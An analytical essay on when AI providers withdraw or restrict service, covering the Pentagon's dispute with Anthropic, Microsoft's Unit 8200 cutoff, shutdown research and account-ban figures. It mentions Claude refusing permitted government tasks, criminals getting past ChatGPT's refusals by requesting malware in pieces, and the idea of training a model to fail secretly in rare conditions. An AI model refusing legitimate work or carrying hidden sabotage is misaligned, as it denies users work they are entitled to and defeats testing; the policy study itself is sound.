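By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful model. This change added very little safety if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. If the officials were right to be alarmed, undiscovered jailbreaks are still a risk, because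 the classifier was a fix for one known technique. Officials settled for less than the unbypassable safeguards that, according to press accounts, they had first wanted. Many experts think such safeguards are impossible for any current model.

In return for the US lifting its export controls, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It had already done some of this, and its testing with the government went back nearly two years.

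Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have given Anthropic and the officials a more precise basis for their discussion on June 12, although the companies drafting it have an interest in a high threshold for shutdowns.

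On June 26 OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and would first give it to a small group of vetted partners, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system in which AI companies could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary system. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors in its share sale prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business.

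## What happens when the customer is an army?

An army is harder to cut off than a social network or an oil refiner because it belongs to a government, which can dictate contract terms, change suppliers or punish a provider that refuses. Microsoft nevertheless disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. Five months later the US government banned Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon justified its part of the ban by saying that Anthropic might disable them during a war.

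### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. They reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) says the article prompted Microsoft to open a review. Microsoft's standard terms already forbade customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

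Finding out whether the unit had broken that rule was harder, because a provider that doesn't read its customers' files may have to rely on press reports to learn about a breach. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation, so Microsoft searched its own financial statements, internal documents and emails. It found evidence for parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

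On September 25, Microsoft "ceased and disabled" some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It kept the ministry as a customer and continued its work on Israel's cybersecurity.

The unit had probably moved the recordings by then. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting the Guardian, reports that the unit appears to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions. If the sources are right, Microsoft disabled the storage about six weeks after the unit had emptied it. The unit still lost some AI services, and Microsoft stopped supplying something its rules forbade, but there is no evidence that the surveillance stopped. The press had also given the unit far more warning than Parler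 or Nayara got.

### The contract that forbids a cutoff

If the report is correct, the choice of AWS would make sense for a customer that had just had trouble with Microsoft. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. According to Misbar (2025), leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry show that the contract forbids both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. So Amazon, which suspended Parler over its users' posts, may have promised never to suspend an Israeli government customer.

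The contract also reportedly requires a company to send Israel a coded payment if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The Wire reports that the amount is based on the country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1) and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39).

Both companies denied evading legally binding orders. Google also said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract and that "nothing has changed", according to a second summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This is hard to reconcile with the leaked clause, unless Google's rules formally apply to Israel but Google has given up the right to restrict service to enforce them.

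Despite the clause, the companies can still cut Israel off in practice, because they run the servers. Doing so would breach the contract, which is a strong deterrent with $1.2 billion at stake but might not outweigh a binding order from an American court.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to give it similar freedom. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that it got through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

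Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it thought Anthropic was the wrong one.

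The Pentagon thought the law should limit the military and suppliers should not add limits of their own. It also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, swore that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a military planner would understandably object.

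Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous for the military to use with forcing Anthropic to supply it because the military cannot do without it.

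### The ban

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon and has invested heavily in Anthropic.

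In this case the customer, the Pentagon, was cutting off its provider, Anthropic. Anthropic had not threatened to withdraw Claude, and Hegseth's order required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover.

On March 3 Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers to protect its computer systems from sabotage. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the ban affected them. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its civilian work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

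The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. The label did not even stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. That exception is strange if the Pentagon feared sabotage, because writing a system's software is an opportunity to sabotage it.

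### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The government's whole written case for the label was a four-page memo that Michael signed on March 2. He argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's limits. He wrote that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

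Claude Gov does not run on Anthropic's own computers, where this would be a fair worry. Two Anthropic executives swore that the company's role ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot see what users ask, change the model, send out a software update or shut the model down. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. In April, Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" of any kind, as Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reported.

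The Pentagon produced no evidence to the contrary, and its argument changed. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second sworn statement dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The Pentagon's lawyers then told the California court that the danger was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

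Sabotage during training is harder to rule out, because a company could in principle train a model to fail only in rare circumstances that the Pentagon's testers never tried. But the Pentagon could keep using the version it had already tested, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

Whether a provider can withdraw a service in practice therefore depends on who runs it and who controls the updates. Microsoft ran the data centre in the Netherlands, so it could disable the Israeli unit's storage without the unit's help. Anthropic made Claude Gov, but others ran it and the Pentagon decided when to replace it. Anthropic could still withhold the next model, but that would not stop an operation already under way. A cloud company that hosts Claude Gov for the military might be able to stop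 it much faster, but the sworn evidence about Anthropic does not establish whether it could.

Anthropic also lost the means to enforce its own rules when it gave up control. It could not see the Pentagon's requests, so it had no direct way to know whether anyone was using Claude for mass surveillance. The judge described the limits as purely contractual.

Anthropic can also restrict a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Such a refusal differs from a cutoff because nobody at Anthropic decides at that moment to withdraw anything, but it could have much the same effect on a soldier who needs an answer at once.

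### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two labels in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the other label while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

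| Question | Judge Lin, August 27 | Appeals court majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law? | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Was Anthropic one? | No, because it had openly disagreed about contract terms | Yes, because its restrictions might stop Claude from working as needed |
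| Did the government punish free speech? | Yes, it retaliated for public criticism | No, it acted on the refusal of an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, it got prompt notice and could then contest the decision |
| Outcome | Label unlawful, along with the wider bans | Label stands |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law Lin considered requires an adversary, and she thought Congress had meant hidden sabotage, which is quite different from a supplier stating its terms in public. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It told Congress that no milder measure would work but did not say which ones it had considered. The risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

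Lin also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own warning. On March 4, the day after Hegseth applied the label, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Anthropic had not asked for such an order, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors.

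Katsas thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

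This reasoning holds even if Anthropic has no kill switch, because a model can refuse a task without anyone intervening. It is a good reason to buy a different model but a weaker one to call the maker a sabotage risk, and the evidence about Claude Gov was thin. The refusals at the CDC involved the commercial model. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation when talking to a contractor, but the California record shows no attempt to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

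The evidence on free speech is mixed. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports Katsas. But Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. A dispute over military contract terms also cannot explain why the federal housing agency had to stop using Claude. Lin is more convincing about the government-wide ban, which the appeals court was not reviewing.

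Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented, disagreeing with the majority about the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within that definition, but this is almost certainly an error for "did not fall", since she dissented from a ruling against Anthropic.

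On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority was wrong to rely on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind.

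As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Under the two current decisions, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but other agencies can use it.

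### Leaving before the provider can

The Pentagon began removing Claude although Anthropic had not withdrawn it, apparently could not switch it off, and had offered to help with a handover. The possibility that Claude or Anthropic might refuse something in future was reason enough to remove it. A weaker customer would have had to accept that risk or negotiate, but the Pentagon could use another supplier. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military.

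An army can reasonably prefer equipment that works without the maker's continuing consent, because no commander wants to discover during a battle that a supplier objects to the mission. A foreign army has a further reason for caution, since an order from Washington took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. But the Pentagon could have avoided depending on Anthropic by letting the contract lapse and buying from someone else. By also trying to keep Anthropic away from every other agency and contractor, it made refusing much riskier for the next supplier. Anthropic makes this argument in its petition, which Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises as a warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

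The next supplier will face the same demand. In January, before the ban, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A provider that accepts this wording loses the usual ground for a cutoff, because it can no longer cite a lawful use as a breach. Unlike the reported Nimbus clause, however, the wording does not expressly stop a provider from suspending service.

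Even the Pentagon found it hard to leave its provider completely. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. By about mid-April, according to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

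## Does the power to withdraw service make AI safer?

The Pentagon treated a supplier's possible control over an AI model as a danger. Some AI safety researchers see the same control as a protection, because testing before release doesn't find every fault. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it when a fault appears, but once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

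### The case for keeping a model on the company's servers

Shevlane made this argument in *Structured Access* (2022), when OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of a model that people could use only through an interface. Structured access means letting people use an AI system without giving them what they would need to copy or change it. Anyone who has a model's weights can pass them on, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Someone who has only an account can use the model, but on conditions that the company can tighten later.

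Microsoft researchers worried about offensive answers from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but people who found a substitute online got the whole chatbot. Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information could not separate good uses from bad ones. By contrast, a company that hosts a model can watch what people do with it and close individual accounts.

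Developers can also build controls into software that runs on a customer's own computer, such as licence keys that expire. Shevlane considered these less secure, and the developer cannot see what the customer is doing. Not seeing misuse matters as much as being unable to cut the customer off, because a company cannot act on misuse it never learns about.

This arrangement gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access, and that publishing a model spreads power less evenly than it seems to. Anyone can use a published model, but without a say in how others use it, and those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most. This is a fair answer to the claim that open release is automatically democratic, but it offers little to a customer who has lost an account unless somebody sets those outside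 rules.

### From single accounts to whole data centres

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) turned the idea into a plan for emergencies. A company can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, and people then use its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and spends several months tracking down the culprits. The plan covers only models that a company still controls. O'Brien and colleagues say that such restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model is open.

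*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the role of companies that rent out computing power. The most advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of chips, so a cloud company could refuse to run a dangerous model even if its developer wanted to keep it going. The paper also proposes that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers and check what those customers are doing. A cloud company can probably tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a model and how much computing power it has used, but it cannot tell what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and data. A developer that loses access might also move to a country with weaker oversight, so the scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

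More recent work looks more closely at whether shutdown would work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly simple while an AI system stays in data centres. If the system has spread beyond them, the authorities must first find the machines it is running on.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to control AI models while people are using them. One is an off switch with four parts: slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a model version with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari rated the switch "currently deployable", which means only that companies already sell the necessary technology. AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer part of it. The procedures Ansari lists for them cover rule-breaking customers and models due for retirement, but not closing a platform in a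 catastrophe.

Ansari also found that the controls work best against an ordinary user who breaks the rules. An off switch protects the public only if whoever controls it is willing to use it, and a state that runs the model itself may not be. None of the 20 controls was adequate against such a state, and 17 were plainly inadequate.

### Bans for fraud, hacking and propaganda

AI companies use the power to withdraw service mostly against individual accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the January edition of the same report. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's appeal figures for the earlier period.

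| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 (3.3%) |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 (10.6%) |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold, but dangerous use may not have risen as much. Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts in unsupported countries or breaking its terms of service, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. It gives one total for all these reasons, so a fraudster counts the same as a student in Shanghai who wanted help with an essay. By mid-2026 it was also tightening its controls on Chinese users, which may account for some of the rise.

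The appeals are more worrying because the share that succeeded tripled between the two periods, while appeals stayed at about 3.5% of bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them.

OpenAI instead counts networks of accounts, and it disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one group of accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals developing programs to steal passwords and control other people's computers. When ChatGPT refused their direct requests, Russian-language operators asked for the code in pieces, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

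The 2026 bans covered a similar range. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists accounts whose users posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and people typing into ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI banned a pro-Russia group behind a supposed Israeli think tank that used real researchers' names, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026).

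It is hard to tell how much harm these bans prevented. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two propaganda campaigns, probably from China. One blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs. OpenAI concluded that neither seemed to have drawn much genuine engagement, and it put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of a scale for how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it closed or what the operators did next.

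There is some evidence that banned users carry on. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work. One user with ties to Chinese law enforcement described plans for an influence operation that would rely partly on Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI can close that user's account, but it can't stop Chinese police from running an open-weight model on their own computers.

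A broader study has the same gap. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from AI incident databases and classified the responses in 6,893 of them, including withdrawn features and suspended services. It recorded press reports of what companies had done or promised, but did not check whether the companies did it or whether it reduced the harm.

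### The teddy bear

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company, over Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear for children. The bear ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and testers from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, got it to explain sexual fetishes in detail. OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported that OpenAI confirmed the suspension after the group published its findings. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported that FoloToy then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit.

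Malay Mail (2025) reported that the bear was back on sale within about two weeks. FoloToy said it had spent a full week on testing and strengthening its safeguards. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found that the models customers could choose for the toy included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Neither company responded when asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension. MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reported that FoloToy's website now named ByteDance's Coze as the bear's chatbot.

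The suspension probably helped to get the bear taken off sale and audited, although the bad publicity might have done that anyway. But it could not fix everything PIRG had found, because OpenAI could withdraw only its own model. When the testers ran the bear on a model from Mistral, the toy told them where to find knives and pills and how to light matches. Its safety therefore also depended on Mistral, ByteDance and FoloToy.

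### When a shutdown prevents more harm than it causes

A simple calculation shows why it matters where abusers go. In this invented example, criminals use an AI model for fraud that costs their victims $100,000 a day. Call this harm H. If the company shuts the model down for everyone, a share of the fraud, s, moves to other models, so the shutdown prevents harm of H(1 − s) a day. It also costs legitimate users an amount L, say $30,000 a day. The shutdown breaks even when the two are equal:

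H(1 − s) = L, so s = 1 − L/H = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

If half the fraud moves elsewhere, the shutdown prevents $50,000 of harm a day, for a net benefit of $20,000. If 90% moves, it prevents only $10,000, for a net loss of $20,000. If legitimate users lose more than the fraud costs, the shutdown does net harm even if no fraud moves.

None of the threat reports estimates s. Parler's users visited fringe sites about as often after the shutdown as before, which suggests that s can be close to 1 when substitutes are easy to find. L could also be large. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, and a general shutdown would take that help away too. The figure is the company's own count, and it compares numbers of uses, not the money involved.

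The result changes if the company closes only the criminals' accounts. If mistakes then cost legitimate users $1,000 a day instead of $30,000, the break-even share rises to 99%, so the bans are worthwhile even if nearly all the fraud moves elsewhere. This is the best argument for routine bans, and it holds even if they don't stop most abusers for good.

A shutdown also prevents more harm if the substitute is weaker. If the criminals can do only half as much damage with the model they move to, the shutdown prevents H(1 − s/2). Even if 90% of the fraud moves, that is $55,000 a day, well above the $30,000 cost. Withdrawing the best model can therefore be useful when worse ones are freely available, but the benefit shrinks as the others catch up.

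Rare disasters are harder to fit into the calculation because nobody can measure their probability with much confidence. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of helping to cause $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 million a day, and a shutdown that costs users $30,000 is worthwhile unless more than 97% of the risk moves elsewhere. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected harm is $10,000 a day, and the same shutdown does more harm than good.

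### Ten abusers in 10,000 accounts

To close only the abusers' accounts, a company must know which ones they are. In another invented example, a service has 10,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to abusers. An automated check catches 95% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers | 10 | 9.5 |
| Legitimate users | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

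Only 9.5 of the 109.4 flagged accounts, about 9%, belong to abusers, so if the company banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten legitimate users for each abuser. The check is good, but abusers are so rare that a 1% error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

A second review makes bans much more accurate. Suppose a person checks each flagged account, recognises 90% of the abusers and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. The company would ban about 8.6 abusers and 5 legitimate users, so 63% of its bans would be correct. It would miss about one more abuser but ban about 95 fewer legitimate users. Reviewing millions of bans this way would need a large staff, which gives companies a reason to rely on automated checks and let users appeal.

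Appeals are a poor measure of how many wrongful bans remain. Anthropic's 10.6% success rate covers only people who appealed. Some innocent users probably gave up or opened another account, while abusers with thousands of accounts had little reason to appeal each ban. The share of wrongful bans among people who didn't appeal could therefore be higher or lower than 10.6%.

### What a cutoff comes too late to stop

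A company can act only after it notices the abuse, and it may need outside help to do so. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers were already using ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling schemes. Closing their accounts might protect future victims, but it could not return money the scammers had already taken.

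A single answer from an AI model can be enough to cause some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains a design for a dangerous pathogen and circulates it. The company can stop the next user from getting one, but it cannot recall the first design. They therefore want automatic filters to block such answers before they reach anyone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which are AI systems that act on their own. Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not undo everything it has done in other systems, so its operator should identify irreversible actions beforehand and control them more strictly.

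If someone steals a model's weights, the provider loses the main advantage of hosting it, because the thief can run the model without an account. The theft may also endanger other companies' models. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use one company's leaked model to find ways around a second company's safeguards faster than the second company can repair them. The second company shuts its model down for everyone, including approved customers, because the attackers might take over their accounts. A company that wants to keep the power to withdraw a model must therefore protect the weights at least as carefully as it monitors its users.

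### When customers can no longer do without it

In the past, companies could withdraw AI systems quickly because few people relied on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to do this as more customers built products on their models.

OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o and other older models with GPT-5. It announced their return after about 72 hours of angry protest, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*. Users forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back even though it had not been withdrawn in an emergency and they had a newer model to use. Three months later, GPT-4o was the model behind the teddy bear's sexual answers, and Landymore reported several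 lawsuits alleging that it had contributed to users' deaths.

A business may depend on a model much more than those users did. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that people in charge may refuse to take an AI system offline even when they see that they should. A shutdown could cost them revenue, disrupt an essential service, meet opposition from powerful investors, or require them to admit that they backed the wrong project. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation can keep the legal right and physical means to stop a system but lose the staff and skills needed to work without that system. In the first calculation, L grows as customers come to depend on the model, so a given amount of misuse is less likely to justify a shutdown.

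Companies can keep L low with narrower cutoffs, such as banning one user, disabling a single feature, or restricting a model to approved customers until they understand the problem. This works when the fault is in one place. It would not have helped in the leaked-model scenario, where attackers could also have used the approved accounts.

Customers can also arrange a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 was much less damaging because users could often return to an older Anthropic model. But an earlier model is a safe substitute only if it lacks the same fault, and a customer that gets both models from one company loses both if that company closes its account. O'Brien and colleagues also note that some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, may be too dangerous to give to an AI model even with a fallback.

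An untested fallback may fail when customers need it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want AI companies to train staff on likely emergencies and decide in advance who may order a shutdown. They cite Toyota's production line, where any worker could stop production by pulling a cord. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that outside assessors grade a team's preparations. A team gets the lowest grade if it has not considered how to respond if its model causes harm, and the next grade if it has considered some responses but not switching the model off. The top grade requires a comprehensive system for responding.

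Rehearsals could also show how dependent a customer has become. A hospital that normally uses an AI model to schedule operations could spend one day every three months doing it by hand. If the staff manage, the company that runs the model can withdraw it in an emergency with much less risk to patients. If they struggle, the hospital learns this on a day when it can switch the model back on.

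## When does a cutoff become commercial or political pressure?

A hospital that could not operate for a day without its AI model would be dangerous to disconnect in an emergency and easy to pressure. Its supplier could demand more money, or a government with authority over the supplier could demand something else. The threat might work even if nobody carried it out. Economists have studied this kind of pressure between companies since the 1970s, and two political scientists explained in 2019 how states can apply it.

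### The publisher and the printing press

Economists call this kind of squeeze hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and the other $4,000 pays back the purchase price. Once the press is in place, the only other interested publisher would pay $3,500 a day. Because the owner has no better offer, the first publisher can break its promise and pay just over $3,500, almost $2,000 a day less than it agreed to.

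The owner can also pressure the publisher. A newspaper with no other press available loses heavily if the owner pulls out, so the owner can demand more than $5,500, perhaps by claiming that maintenance has become expensive. Klein and colleagues thought this threat was credible even if pulling out would be illegal and a court might forbid it, because even a very short stoppage costs the newspaper a lot. Parler, for example, was offline for the ten days it waited for a judge's decision.

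None of this requires a monopoly. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) described how many suppliers may compete for a customer at first, but few remain realistic choices once one side has invested in the other. A company can therefore be vulnerable to pressure from its supplier and still have no antitrust case. Williamson (1979) had pointed out in *Transaction-Cost Economics* that customers who buy something unspecialised are much safer because they can easily switch suppliers.

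Cloud customers make this kind of investment when they build their databases and logins around one provider, and AI customers make it when their engineers spend months learning how a particular model behaves. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a month for a model, and another supplier offers an equally good one at the same price, but switching would cost $120,000 in new code and testing. Over a year, the current supplier could raise its price by up to $10,000 a month before switching became cheaper.

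If the company had kept its software compatible with both models, switching might cost only $12,000, and the supplier could add no more than $1,000 a month. Maintaining that compatibility might cost $24,000 a year. It would save up to $108,000 in a year with a full squeeze and nothing otherwise, so it is worth paying for if the company thinks a squeeze is more than about 22% likely. Klein and colleagues predicted this sort of waste, in which customers spend money without getting a better product. They pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need, and invest less in anything that ties them to one supplier.

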